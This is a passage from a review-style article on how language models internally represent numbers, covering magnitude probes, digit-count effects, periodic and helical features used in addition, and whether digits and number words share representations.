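They argue that transfer is poor because a probe trained on only one notation is underdetermined. Suppose one component of the hidden state holds the logarithm of the value in both notations, while another holds the length of the written number. In decimals, the two rise together, so a probe can rely on either. In scientific notation, length has little to do with size, since 5.7 × 10² and 5.7 × 10⁸ are equally long. A decimal probe that relied partly on length would then fail, even though both notations share the first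 component. Training on both notations would force the probe to use only the shared component.

A similar shortcut may explain why transfer from scientific notation to decimals was the worse of the two. The last token of 5.7 × 10² is the exponent, which alone predicts the number's logarithm about as well as digit count does. A probe that relied on that final digit would fail on decimals, where the last digit is almost unrelated to size.

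This explanation is plausible, but the toy model with a separate component for each notation fits the joint probe's success equally well. Strictly separate components would give no transfer, and the actual scores are well above zero, so the two notations probably share something. The choice of layer also complicates the comparison. Yuchi and colleagues chose each probe's layer by its performance on its own notation, and the best probes for scientific notation were near the top of the model. The decimal probe may therefore have been tested on scientific notation at a layer where the model had not finished processing it.

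Testing a third notation could help decide between the two explanations. If a probe trained on decimals and scientific notation also read "five hundred and seventy" correctly, a shared direction would be much more likely, because the probe could not have learned a separate component for words. Research on older models gives little guidance on number words. In *Probing for Multilingual Numerical Understanding in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Johnson, Mak and colleagues (2020) tested three BERT-era models on number words in English, Japanese, Danish and French. Classifiers trained on the models' representations could tell well-formed number words from malformed ones, but mostly could not reliably tell which of two numbers was larger.

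### What the probes read and what the models answer

Yuchi and colleagues also trained a probe at the end of the prompt to predict which of the two numbers was larger. It was right 93.5% to 98.9% of the time, depending on the model. When they asked the same models to answer in words after one worked example, accuracy was between 50% and 70%. GPT-4.1, a larger model whose hidden states they could not inspect, scored 94%. They report that the open models were 100% accurate when both numbers were in the same notation.

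Comparing two magnitude readings couldn't fully explain the comparison probe's success. When Yuchi and colleagues picked the number with the larger predicted size, accuracy fell once the two numbers were within a factor of two of each other, and reached chance at differences below about 15%. This is hard to reconcile with Mistral's median error of 2.3%, unless a minority of readings are far worse. In four of the seven models, the comparison probe stayed much more accurate on close pairs. Yuchi and colleagues infer that these models carry out the comparison internally, and the comparison seems to use something more precise than the linear magnitude reading.

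The comparison between the probe and the models' own answers isn't even, which weakens the title's suggestion that the models have this knowledge and can't express it. The probe learned from 8,000 labelled questions, while the model saw one example. Llama-2 and Mistral almost always chose the second number, which was the correct choice in that example. When Yuchi and colleagues swapped the order in the example, Llama-2 switched to the first number every time. These two models' scores of about 50% therefore show mainly that they hadn't picked up the task. With five examples all the models did better, although the small ones remained near chance on numbers within about 7% of each other.

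Fine-tuning the model itself on the same 8,000 questions gives a fairer comparison. Yuchi and colleagues did this in two ways, one with an extra term that rewards hidden states from which the comparison probe can read the right answer. The table gives the percentage correct.

| Model | Stated answer, one example | Comparison probe | Stated answer, fine-tuned | Stated answer, fine-tuned with probe term |
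|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8 | 95.6 | 86.7 | 89.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2 | 97.4 | 84.1 | 95.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.8 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 94.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.1 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 95.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.0 | 96.4 | 95.7 | 99.3 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 53.4 | 93.5 | 87.8 | 90.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0 | 98.9 | 96.2 | 99.0 |

Ordinary fine-tuning closed most of the gap, so a difference in training explains much of it. The probe term added 3.2 percentage points on average, which suggests that better internal comparisons help the model answer. But fine-tuning changes the model's weights, and Yuchi and colleagues acknowledge that they never altered a hidden state while a model was answering, so the result doesn't show whether the original models used the information the probe read. A similar term for the magnitude probe brought no improvement, perhaps because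 that probe's readings were already accurate on these questions.

### Jumps where the digit count changes

If hidden states recorded only magnitude, nothing special would happen between 9 and 10. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* tested this in six models with the numbers 4 to 20. It compared purely logarithmic distances with a formula that adds a fixed amount whenever two numbers differ in digit count:

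$$d(m, n) = |\log m - \log n| + \lambda\,[\text{different digit count}].$$

The formula with the jump fitted better in every model, at all the middle and late layers the study had chosen in advance. The step from 9 to 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times as long as the average step between neighbours, although on a logarithmic scale it should be shorter than the steps just before it. Around 15, where the digit count stays the same, the steps were of normal length. The jump formula's advantage was 4 to 13 times larger between 99 and 100 than between 9 and 10, and it nearly vanished around 150. Llama-3 has single tokens for both 9 and 10 and still showed the first jump, so that jump doesn't require a change in the number of tokens.

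These jumps come from decimal notation, because nothing about the quantity ten would produce one, but they don't rule out an abstract representation of magnitude. In five of the six models, adding a constant to the distances across the boundary described the jump better than multiplying them by a factor. This is expected if the model stores digit count in a separate component and leaves the magnitude scale intact. The main direction of change near the boundary was also nearly perpendicular to the direction elsewhere. That fits a separate component, but unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. If the component is separate, a probe could ignore digit count and read the same size from every notation.

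The extra component affects the output. For pairs at the same logarithmic distance, five of the six models showed a wider gap between the logits of the two answer options when the numbers had different digit counts. One of the five, the base version of Llama-3, chose its answer by position, so a wider gap doesn't mean a more accurate answer. The models may compare numbers partly by length, which is a sensible shortcut for whole numbers written in digits but a bad one for scientific notation.

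### Similarity between numbers and between strings

The digits 911 can stand for a quantity or for a telephone number, and in the second case their size is irrelevant. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then tried to predict the ratings from two distances. The numerical one is

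$$d_{\log}(m, n) = 1 - e^{-|\log m - \log n|},$$

which equals one minus the smaller number divided by the larger. (They add a tiny constant so that zero can be included.) The other is the Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character edits that turn one string into the other. By the first measure, 100 and 200 are as far apart as 10 and 20, and by the second, 100 and 200 are one edit apart.

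Numerical distance alone explained 61% of the variance in the ratings, string distance alone explained 21%, and the two together explained 73%. These figures changed when the prompt used programming notation to mark the numbers as strings, as in str(911), or as integers, as in int(911). With str, numerical distance explained 41% and string distance 31%. With int, numerical distance explained 65% and string distance 16%, so string distance still had some influence even when the prompt identified the values as integers.

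A question about "similarity" is ambiguous, since a person might reasonably say that 100 and 200 look alike. Marjieh and colleagues therefore also trained two probes on Llama-3.1-8B, one for numerical distance and one for string distance. The numerical probe's output correlated at 0.92 with numerical distance and at 0.39 with string distance. Some of the correlation with string distance is expected, because numbers that share digits are often close in size. Still, one hidden state evidently contained enough information to arrange the same numbers both by size and by spelling.

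Dehaene's triple-code model, which has separate codes for digits and magnitude, would predict this coexistence. It becomes a problem for format independence when the string code influences a decision that should depend only on size. Marjieh and colleagues tested this with a scenario in which someone needs a concentration of about 785 parts per million and can choose between test tubes with 685 and 791. The nearer value is 791, but 685 shares more digits with the target. Llama-3.1-8B made the string-like choice 37% of the time, and 47% of the time with five-digit numbers. These figures may overstate the influence of spelling, since the model's choice partly depended on which tube came first.

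Campbell and Clark's theory fits the errors of Llama-3.1-8B better than McCloskey's does, because in McCloskey's model the written form has no influence once the reader has converted it. GPT-4o made the same error in 0.02% of the three-digit problems and 0.41% of the five-digit ones, although string distance predicted its similarity ratings almost as well as numerical distance did. A string code can therefore be prominent in one task and have almost no effect on another. Its presence in a hidden state alone does not show that the model lacks an abstract magnitude.

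## Periodic features and digit-by-digit codes

A magnitude code suits comparisons better than exact sums, because a small error in size turns 17 into 16 or 18. Language models also represent numbers with periodic features, which place each number on a circle. A feature with period $T$ puts $n$ at the angle $360° \times n/T$, so numbers that differ by $T$ have the same position. At period 10, for example, 7, 17 and 207 are all at 252°. The angle encodes $n$ modulo $T$, the remainder after division by $T$, but not the size of $n$.

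A digit-by-digit code seems harder to make format-independent than a magnitude code. Seventeen is smaller than ninety in any notation, but its last digit is 7 only in base 10.

### A number as a set of angles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combine a straight line with four circles. They model the hidden state of a number $a$ as $h(a) \approx C\,B(a)^\top$, where

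$$B(a) = \Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{5},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{5},\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{10},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{10},\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{100},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{100}\Big].$$

The matrix $C$, which they fit to the model's hidden states, assigns a direction to each of the nine coordinates. With a single period the numbers would lie along a helix, like the steps of a spiral staircase, and Kantamneni and Tegmark keep the name for the version with four. (One coordinate does no work, since $\sin(\pi a)$ is zero for every whole number.)

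| | 12 | 17 | 12 + 17 = 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear term | 12 | 17 | 29 |
| Period 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° |
| Period 5 | 144° | 144° | 288° |
| Period 10 | 72° | 252° | 324° |
| Period 100 | 43.2° | 61.2° | 104.4° |

Period 5 can't distinguish 12 from 17, because both leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, but period 2 can, because 12 is even and 17 is odd. Together these two angles determine the last digit, so the period-10 angle adds no information. Recovering the whole number also requires an approximate magnitude. For example, if the last digit is 7 and the linear term gives 15 with an error of at most 4, the number must be 17. A logarithmic scale like the one Cacioli measured would also work if it were accurate enough to leave only one number with the right last digit.

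Short periods protect against noise. At period 100, neighbouring numbers are 3.6° apart, so an error of 10° changes the number read off by nearly three. At period 10, they are 36° apart, and the same error leaves the last digit unchanged. Kantamneni and Tegmark think models use angles for this reason, much as people add with decimal digits when a slide rule isn't precise enough.

Addition becomes rotation. In the table, each angle for 29 is the sum of the angles for 12 and 17, minus a full turn where necessary. But a network can't get this result by simply adding the two hidden states, because

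$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta,$$

and the right-hand side contains products. Some nonlinear part of the network has to compute or approximate them.

### Periodic features at work in addition

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), Zhou, Fu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a 48-layer model, on sums such as "Put together 15 and 93", with addends up to 260. They report 99.7% accuracy on unseen sums. They passed the output of each attention and MLP layer through the unembedding to see which numbers' scores it raised. Some layers raised the scores of all numbers near 108, the right answer. Others raised the scores of all numbers that have the same remainder as 108 when divided by a particular number. The MLP in layer 33, for example, raised the scores of even numbers, which like 108 leave no remainder when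 divided by 2.

Zhou and colleagues then applied a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into waves of different periods, to the scores of the tokens "0" to "520". The strongest short waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. On whole numbers, a wave of period 2.5 repeats every five, so it carries information about the remainder modulo 5. To test whether the model needs these waves, they filtered them out of the layers' outputs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after each intervention, counting periods up to about 10 as short.

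| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long periods | 99.1 | 35.9 | 5.9 |
| Short periods | 78.4 | 98.1 | 27.1 |

Removing long-period components from the MLPs caused errors of 10, 50 or 100, but the model still got the last digit right. Its answers were off by less than 6 when short-period components were removed from attention instead. These errors are good causal evidence that the fine-tuned model combines an estimate of size with exact remainders.

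The periodic features came from pre-training on ordinary text. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on the sums from scratch, it developed no such features and reached 94.4% accuracy. The much smaller GPT-2-small reached only 54.0% from scratch, but 100% in all five runs when it started with pretrained token embeddings.

The evidence is weaker for models without fine-tuning. Phi-2 and GPT-J showed similar periodic features when Zhou and colleagues gave them four worked examples. The researchers couldn't inspect the hidden states of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but these models' errors were all multiples of 10. A model that computed remainders accurately but magnitude poorly would make such errors, but so would one that added column by column and made a mistake in the tens column.

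Kantamneni and Tegmark studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B without fine-tuning, on sums of numbers from 0 to 99. They tested the helix by activation patching, replacing the hidden state of the first addend with a nine-coordinate helical approximation of the first addend's state from another sum. They then measured how much the score of that other sum's answer rose. At the best layer in GPT-J, the helical approximation raised the score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the complete hidden state. An approximation using the nine directions in which the states varied most raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial with nine terms raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect, so the formula is not flexible enough to fit any arrangement of the numbers.

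They also traced the calculation through GPT-J's 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27:

1. The hidden states at the two addends hold a helix for each.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last position of the prompt.
3. MLPs 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum.
4. MLPs 19 to 27, with a few attention heads, turn that helix into scores for the answer tokens.

Two measurements support placing the boundary at layer 19. Up to layer 18, a helix of the sum fits the MLPs' outputs increasingly well, and most of their effect on the answer passes through later layers. From layer 19 on, the helix fits less well, and more of each MLP's effect goes directly to the output scores.

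Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs use the trigonometric identity above in step 3, but they couldn't isolate that computation. The sum's helix also had a weaker causal effect in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other two models. On dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving $x - a = 0$, the nine main directions of variation did better than the helix, so the helix isn't the only structure that matters.

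The two studies differ on which parts of a model handle remainders. In fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, attention did much of this computation, while in GPT-J the MLPs built the whole helix representing the sum. The studies used different models and methods, so both findings may be right, but neither is likely to hold for language models in general.

### One circle for each digit

Levy and Geva propose a related code with a separate circle for each decimal digit. A digit $d$ sits at $36° \times d$ on its circle, so 375 has angles of 108°, 252° and 180° for its hundreds, tens and units. The units angle is the same as the helix's period-10 angle, but the tens angle differs from the helix's period-100 angle. On the tens circle, 10 and 19 coincide, and 19 and 20 are 36° apart. On the helix's period-100 circle, 10 and 19 are 32.4° apart, and 19 and 20 are 3.6° apart.

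They fitted two-dimensional linear probes to predict each digit's point on its circle, using 1,800 numbers up to 2,000 and testing on 200 others. The probes recovered the entire number about as often in Mistral 7B (92%) as in Llama 3 8B (91%), although the two models split numbers into tokens differently. The same method in other bases usually recovered at most 20% of the numbers, though base 5 did better. Treating the entire number as a single angle on a circle of 2,000 steps recovered less than 1%.

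These accuracies don't settle whether the models have a circle for each digit or a helix with longer periods. Subtracting 16.2° from the period-100 angle of any number gives an angle within 16.2° of the correct point for its tens digit. These points are 36° apart, so rounding to the nearest one gives the right digit. A probe could therefore read the tens digit perfectly from a noise-free helix.

Levy and Geva's intervention is more informative. They gave Llama prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and, at layer 3, reversed the hidden state along both directions of one digit's probe. This should shift that digit by 5 and leave the others unchanged, so flipping the tens digit of 375 should give 325. The model produced exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and about half the outputs were close, with an error of around one in the flipped digit. A comparable edit along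 a linear magnitude direction produced the intended number less than 1% of the time. The digit directions clearly influence the output, but the edit failed to give the exact number in at least 85% of cases, so the model may well use other codes too. Levy and Geva also had to amplify the edit by a factor of 19, chosen as the largest factor at which the model still answered with a number.

The models' mistakes also suggest that they represent numbers digit by digit. When Llama added several numbers, about 80% of its wrong answers differed from the right one in a single digit, often not the last. It was also about as accurate at comparing numbers that differed only in the units (94%) as numbers that differed only in the hundreds (92%). A model that relied on magnitude alone should be much more accurate when the hundreds differ.

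### Why a periodic pattern can be misleading

A Fourier transform of the embeddings of "0" to "999" typically shows spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found them in every pretrained system they examined, from GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 to GloVe, an older method that gives each word a fixed vector. The spikes even appear in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text. Such counts involve no arithmetic, and the spikes appear in them because round numbers are more common than their neighbours.

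A spike therefore doesn't show that a model groups numbers by their remainders. Fu and colleagues use a harder test, in which a linear classifier predicts $n$ modulo $T$ from the embedding of $n$. They score it with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect prediction. They trained several small models on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. For $T = 10$, a transformer scored 85 and Gated DeltaNet, a newer recurrent network, scored 78. An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, scored at chance even though its period-10 signal was stronger than the transformer's.

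A toy example based on their proof explains how this can happen. Place every number from 0 to 999 on a line at

$$e(n) = (n \bmod 10) + B\,\lfloor n/10 \rfloor,$$

where $\lfloor n/10 \rfloor$ is the number without its last digit. If $B = 0.001$, then 7, 17 and 27 sit at 7, 7.001 and 7.002. Numbers with the same last digit form a tight cluster, and nine cuts separate all ten clusters. If $B = 20$, the same three numbers sit at 7, 27 and 47, with every other last digit in between. The power at period 10 and its harmonics is identical in both cases, because it depends only on the average position of each group. But a linear classifier with ten classes can divide a line into at most ten stretches, so with $B = 20$ it gets no more than 10.9% right.

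To find out where readable remainders come from, Fu and colleagues retrained the transformer on altered versions of the text or restricted which tokens it could see together. The table gives κ for the last digit.

| Training condition | κ, $T = 10$ |
|---|---|
| Original text | 85.4 |
| At most eight number tokens visible together | 77.2 |
| One number token visible at a time | 45.0 |
| Only two neighbouring tokens visible | 40.6 |
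| Numbers swapped for a sequence from other documents | 28.8 |
| Each number replaced by a random draw | chance |

The spikes remained after every change, but whether remainders could be read depended on the words around a number, such as those in a recipe or a date, and on the other numbers nearby. When the model could see only one number at a time, and so could learn only from the surrounding words, it still reached 45.0. When the sequences of numbers stayed realistic but were no longer linked to the surrounding words, it reached 28.8. The experiment doesn't test whether "12" and "twelve" acquire the same features.

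Training on addition alone can also produce readable remainders, but only when numbers span several tokens. With three-digit tokens, each token of a long sum equals the sum of two input tokens plus a possible carry, modulo 1,000, so the model has to learn remainders. When every addend and answer fitted in one token, the task didn't require remainders, and κ stayed near chance.

### Probes across contexts and layers

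Most of these experiments use bare sums or isolated numbers, and a code found there might not appear in ordinary prose. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling the Mechanisms of Manipulating Numbers in Language Models*, trained probes on numbers in word problems, dates, medical codes and recipes. Each probe projects a hidden state and compares the result with a built-in pattern of sine and cosine waves for each candidate number. They replaced the original numbers with random ones so that a probe couldn't guess from context that a date contains a small number. They then tested the probes on 100 numbers left out of training.

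In six models, most probes identified more than 90% of the unseen numbers. Probes trained on natural text also worked well on sums, but those trained on sums transferred less well to natural text. The code was also similar across layers. Štefánik and colleagues trained a probe on all layers but one and tested it on the remaining layer. For layers between the first and the last, accuracy was 95% to 100% in three models.

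The probes show that "12" has similar representations in a recipe and in a sum, which is substantial evidence of independence from context. But all the numbers were written in digits, so the result doesn't yet show independence from format, which would require "twelve" and "12" to have similar representations in the same recipe.

A model also may not use a code in every task, even when probes can read it accurately. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) looked for periodic features in newer open models' representations of counts. In early layers, probes often mistook the last digit for a neighbouring one, as expected if they were reading a smooth scale of size. In the second half of the network, probes could read the last digit with 33% to 85% accuracy, depending on the model, compared with 15% to 22% for the control with shuffled labels. But intervening on the periodic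 and digit features didn't change the answers, except for a group of digit directions in Gemma 4, so the helix's causal role in addition may not extend to counting.

### Whether the periods belong to digits

The periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 all divide 100, which makes them natural for base-10 notation. Kantamneni and Tegmark partly assumed this, since they chose period 100 with base 10 in mind. Fu and colleagues give more direct evidence that notation determines the periods, from models they trained on addition in other bases. In base 15, the readable remainders were those modulo 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the model learned none, which they attribute to 16 not being a product of smaller coprime numbers.

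This shows that the periods can come from one notation, but a model can still use the resulting code for other notations. English number words are also built on tens, so a model could use the same period-10 circle for "17" and "seventeen". Why the model uses period 10 is a separate question from whether it uses the same circle in every format.

"Twelve" is a useful test because it doesn't contain the word "two". A model can copy the last digit of "thirty-two" from "two", but it has to have learned that "twelve" ends in the digit 2. The same is true of "12" in models such as GPT-J and Llama 3, which have a single token for it that doesn't contain the token "2". Periodic features in these models therefore can't be mere copies of the visible digits. The models learned from text that "12" shares a last digit with "2" and "32", and they could have learned the same about "twelve".

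*Successor Heads* (2023) provides evidence that digits and words share periodic features. The paper studies attention heads that move from one item in a sequence to the next, such as from one month to the next. An unsupervised decomposition of the token representations feeding these heads yielded ten features, one for each remainder modulo 10. The feature for 2 was present in "2", "32" and "172", and also in "second", "February" and "twelve". The paper also used vector arithmetic on these representations to change the meaning of the heads' inputs, so its evidence comes from intervening on the representations as well as reading them.

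This is the best evidence here for a period-10 feature shared across formats, and it includes words that aren't numerals. But it concerns single tokens early in the model, so it may reflect only the similarity between the embeddings of "12" and "twelve".

Levy and Geva tested their probes on the number words from "zero" to "fifty", and the probes got 35 of the 51 right. They could have reached that score while failing on every word from "ten" to "nineteen", so the result doesn't show whether they work on "twelve".

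Most of the causal work on periodic features has used digits alone:

| Study | Forms of number tested | Evidence on periodic or digit codes |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Digits | Filtering changes sums |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | Digits | Patching changes sums |
| Levy and Geva | Digits; words from "zero" to "fifty" | Edits on digits, probes only on words |
| Fu and colleagues | Digits | Probes and controlled training |
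| Štefánik and colleagues | Digits in varied contexts | Probes |
| *Successor Heads* | Digits, number words, ordinals, months | Shared features and vector arithmetic |

A number's last digit doesn't reveal its remainder modulo 3 or 7. Fu and colleagues probed for these remainders in single-token numbers up to 999. For modulo 3, performance was at chance in GPT-2, but κ was 99.8 in Llama-3-8B. DeepSeek-V3, the largest model they tested, scored 84.4 even for modulo 7. Larger models apparently represent more of a number's arithmetic than its final digit. For numbers up to 999,999, performance for modulo 7 was at chance in all seven models tested, which did not include DeepSeek-V3.

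French is a harder test than English, but only for part of the code. French speakers call 92 "quatre-vingt-douze", four twenties and twelve. According to *Arithmetics-Based Decomposition of Numeral Words* (2023), all the numbers from 81 to 99 follow this pattern, with "quatre-vingt" before the word for the remaining 1 to 19. Eighty is a multiple of 2, 5 and 10, so adding it doesn't change the angles at those periods. At period 10, both 12 and 92 have an angle of 72°, so a model could get the angle for "quatre-vingt-douze" by copying it from "douze".

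The tens digit is difficult because none of the French words contains a nine. A model with Levy and Geva's code would have to combine the eight tens in "quatre-vingt" with the one ten in "douze". A model with a helix would need to add 288° and 43.2° on the period-100 circle to reach 331.2°. Researchers could also look for a circle of period 20, which suits French counting better than decimal digits. If this circle appeared for French words but not for "92", the two formats would have at least partly different codes.

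Johnson and colleagues expected French to be the hardest of their four languages because of its base-20 forms, but the ranking varied by task. They concluded that differences between the number systems probably weren't an important cause of the models' errors. But their tests measured grammar and comparison, and a model could do well on both without any periodic code.

Hexadecimal notation would separate a number's value from its spelling more sharply. In hexadecimal, 17 is written "0x11", which ends in 1. A model that copied the last visible digit would place it at 36° on the period-10 circle, while a model that converted the numeral to its value would place it at 252°, the same angle as "17" and "seventeen".

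## Digits, number words and images compared directly

Most experiments on magnitude and periodic features used only digits, but some compared formats within the same model. Format independence combines four claims: one probe can read a value in both formats, a probe fitted on one format works on the other, the numbers have the same geometry in both, and a value has the same effects on later layers in either format. Each experiment below addresses one or two of these claims.

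### Similarity between whole hidden states

*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proposes that language models convert text in different languages, code, arithmetic, images and sound into one common representation, calculate with it, and then translate the result into the required form. The name comes from a neuroscience theory in which one brain region, the hub, combines information from separate regions for sight, hearing and the other senses. For numbers, the proposal is close to McCloskey's single abstract code.

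To test it on arithmetic, they took 1,123 sums and products with results of at most two digits and wrote each one in digits and in English words. They then compared the hidden states at every layer by cosine similarity,

$$\cos(h, h') = \frac{h \cdot h'}{\lVert h \rVert \, \lVert h' \rVert},$$

which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In the toy model that stores digits as $(v, 0)$ and words as $(0, v)$, the similarity between "7" and "seven" would be 0. The comparison covered every expression in digits with every expression in words:

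| Kind of pair | Example | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact translation | "5+3" and "five plus three" | 1,123 |
| Different expression, same value | "5+3" and "two plus six" | 13,293 |
| Different value | "5+3" and "four plus nine" | 1,247,836 |

Exact translations had high similarity. Wu and colleagues discount this result because "5" and "five" already have similar embeddings, so simply averaging the embeddings would produce it. They find it more interesting that expressions with the same value were more similar than expressions with different values, even when they had no number in common.

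A simpler explanation is that sums with the same total have similar operands. The second number in every expression has one digit, so the first numbers of any two sums with the same total differ by at most eight. "47+5" and "forty-eight plus four" both add a small number to one in the forties, whereas most pairs with different totals involve numbers much further apart. A model could therefore produce the pattern without working out 52. A fairer test would check whether "47+5" is closer to "forty-eight plus four" than to "forty-eight plus five", which has a different total but operands that match at least as well.

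The second group seems to include the first, because the second and third counts add up to exactly 1,123 × 1,123, the number of possible pairs. If so, about 8% of the "same value" pairs were exact translations, which would raise that group's average a little.

The advantage of exact translations over other pairs was largest in the early-middle layers and then fell to almost zero. The model may have a shared code that later layers replace with preparations for the next token, or the similarity may come from the embeddings and fade. In either case, the two formats can't occupy entirely separate components in the layers where the advantage exists. But cosine similarity doesn't identify which components overlap, so the result doesn't establish any of the four claims.

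Format influences the hidden state as a whole much more than content does. In *Beyond Language*, Yuan and Su (2026) wrote 18 kinds of reasoning problem, from greatest common divisors to simple logical inferences, in six forms: English, Chinese, French, Python, mathematical notation and structured steps. In five models with 1.6 to 8 billion parameters, they correlated the distances between hidden states with two patterns, one in which distance depends only on the form and one in which it depends only on the kind of problem. At the best layers, the correlations were 0.43 to 0.53 for form and 0.10 to 0.20 for the kind of problem.

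A classifier trained to recognise the 18 kinds of problem in one format recognised them in another 33% to 60% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 5.6% for guessing. This is transfer between formats, as in the second claim, but the classifier identifies the kind of problem rather than a number. Only four of the 18 kinds are arithmetic, and a classifier can recognise a greatest-common-divisor problem without identifying the two numbers in it.

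Hu and colleagues looked at numbers themselves. Their plot of BERT separates digits from number words, but it uses t-SNE, which keeps near neighbours together and distorts longer distances, so the width of the gap between the two formats has no meaning. They also measured angles in Qwen2.5-Math. The direction that separates odd from even numbers in both formats was almost perpendicular to the direction of magnitude (88.8°), while the direction that separates primes from composites was closer to it (68.8°).

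They conclude that the model encodes parity independently of size. This follows partly from the choice of numbers. The odd and even numbers from 1 to 9 both average 5, so the direction between the two groups includes no difference in size. The primes average 4.25 and the composites 6.75, so the direction between those groups has to include some. The angles are compatible with size and parity codes shared by both formats, but a plot of nine numbers is weak support for the claim about geometry.

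### Neurons that respond to "17" and "seventeen"

A joint probe can combine two unrelated codes because the researcher chooses its weights. MLP neurons avoid this problem because each one responds to a pattern in the hidden state that was fixed during the model's training. If one neuron responds to "17" and "seventeen" alike, the model's own processing of the two has something in common.

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, studied 17 open models from five developers, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, and found that every model had neurons whose activity depended strongly on the size of a number. Some were monotonic, meaning their activity only rose or only fell as the number grew. Others had bell-shaped responses, strongest for one number and weaker for its neighbours, much like the overlapping activations on Dehaene's number line.

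The types of neuron found depended on the selection method. Ranking neurons by linear correlation with the number returned only monotonic ones, because a response that rises and then falls has a low linear correlation. A method that also allowed curved responses found hundreds to thousands of neurons with bell-shaped responses in each model. Among the 30 best-tuned neurons, these were common in Llama, Phi and Mistral but rare or absent in Qwen.

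Wu, Zhao and Chen recorded each neuron's activity across a range of numbers, written once in digits and once in words, and correlated the two curves. For bell-shaped neurons in Llama, Phi and Mistral, the correlation was 0.59 to 0.70, and 73% to 83% of these neurons had a correlation above 0.5. For randomly chosen neurons, the correlation was 0.30 to 0.51, presumably because "17" and "seventeen" are alike in many ways that affect even neurons with no special role in representing numbers. The margin over this baseline was large in Phi but modest in Ministral-8B.

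A correlation of 0.59 to 0.70 means that one curve accounts for 35% to 49% of the variance in the other, so the format still changes the response considerably. This partly supports the second claim, since the same fixed reading carries over to some extent from digits to words. The figures cover only bell-shaped neurons, so they don't show whether monotonic neurons, which are closer to a magnitude code, respond to words in the same way.

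The agreement between formats was weaker in the Qwen models. This may be a property of the family, or it may be due to differences in instruction tuning, since all the Qwen models were base versions while the Llama and Mistral models were instruction-tuned. The Phi models included one of each.

The study gives no evidence that the models use these neurons to calculate. In a separate experiment on concepts such as Paris, increasing the activity of the most selective neuron damaged the output instead of making the model write about Paris. A direction that combined many neurons did steer the text. The number neurons may likewise be small parts of a representation spread across many neurons.

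### Moving a value from words into digits

The fourth claim requires an intervention that takes a value from one format and changes what the model does in another. Wu and colleagues tried this on 846 additions with the total written first, such as "4=1+3":

1. Run the model on a worded prefix that determines the next number, such as "Eight equals to five plus", and store the hidden state at the last token. This state should represent "three", which the model is about to write.
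2. Do the same for a prefix that calls for "two", and take the difference between the two states.
3. Run the model on "4=1+" and add a multiple of this difference to the state at the "+", the last token before the missing number.
4. Count a success only if the model writes a number one smaller than the right one and then makes up for it, as in "4=1+2+1".

They intervened at layer 25 in Llama-3 and layer 30 in Llama-2. As they increased the strength of the vector, the success rate rose to more than 90%.

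This is direct evidence that a difference between two values, taken from number words, can change a number the model writes in digits. It supports the fourth claim for numbers a model is about to write. It doesn't test whether the model treats "three" and "3" alike when it reads them.

The late layers are a reason for caution. In the sizes that Wu and colleagues describe, both models have 32 layers, so in Llama-2 the vector went in just before the end. If $v$ is the vector and the remaining layers do little to it, it changes the score of "2" relative to "3" by roughly

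$$(w_{\text{2}} - w_{\text{3}}) \cdot v,$$

leaving out the normalisation step. The rows of the unembedding for "2" and "two" may be similar, just as their embeddings are. A vector that favours "two" over "three" would then favour "2" over "3" directly, with no shared code in the layers where the model calculates. The objection is weaker for Llama-3, where the digit and the word had similar logit-lens probabilities until about layer 25. Comparing the vector with one taken from equations in digits, at several earlier layers, would show whether words have the usual effect.

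Wu and colleagues also argue that the added "+1" shows that the intervention affected the model's reasoning. But once the text reads "4=1+2", adding 1 is the obvious way to make it true, and an unmodified model might well do the same. The "+1" mainly shows that the model could still do arithmetic after the intervention.

Yuan and Su patched hidden states between prose, mathematical notation and code, but they draw a stronger conclusion than their measure supports. They ran the same problem in two forms, patched the last token's state from one run into the other, and counted how many of the ten most likely next tokens stayed the same. To patch only part of the state, they averaged the states for each kind of problem across all six forms and used the ten main directions along which these averages differ.

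| Part of the state replaced | Top-ten tokens unchanged |
|---|---|
| Ten random directions | about 99% |
| Ten directions that separate the kinds of problem | 90–96% |
| Ten directions of greatest variation | 60–74% |
| Everything | 44–56% |

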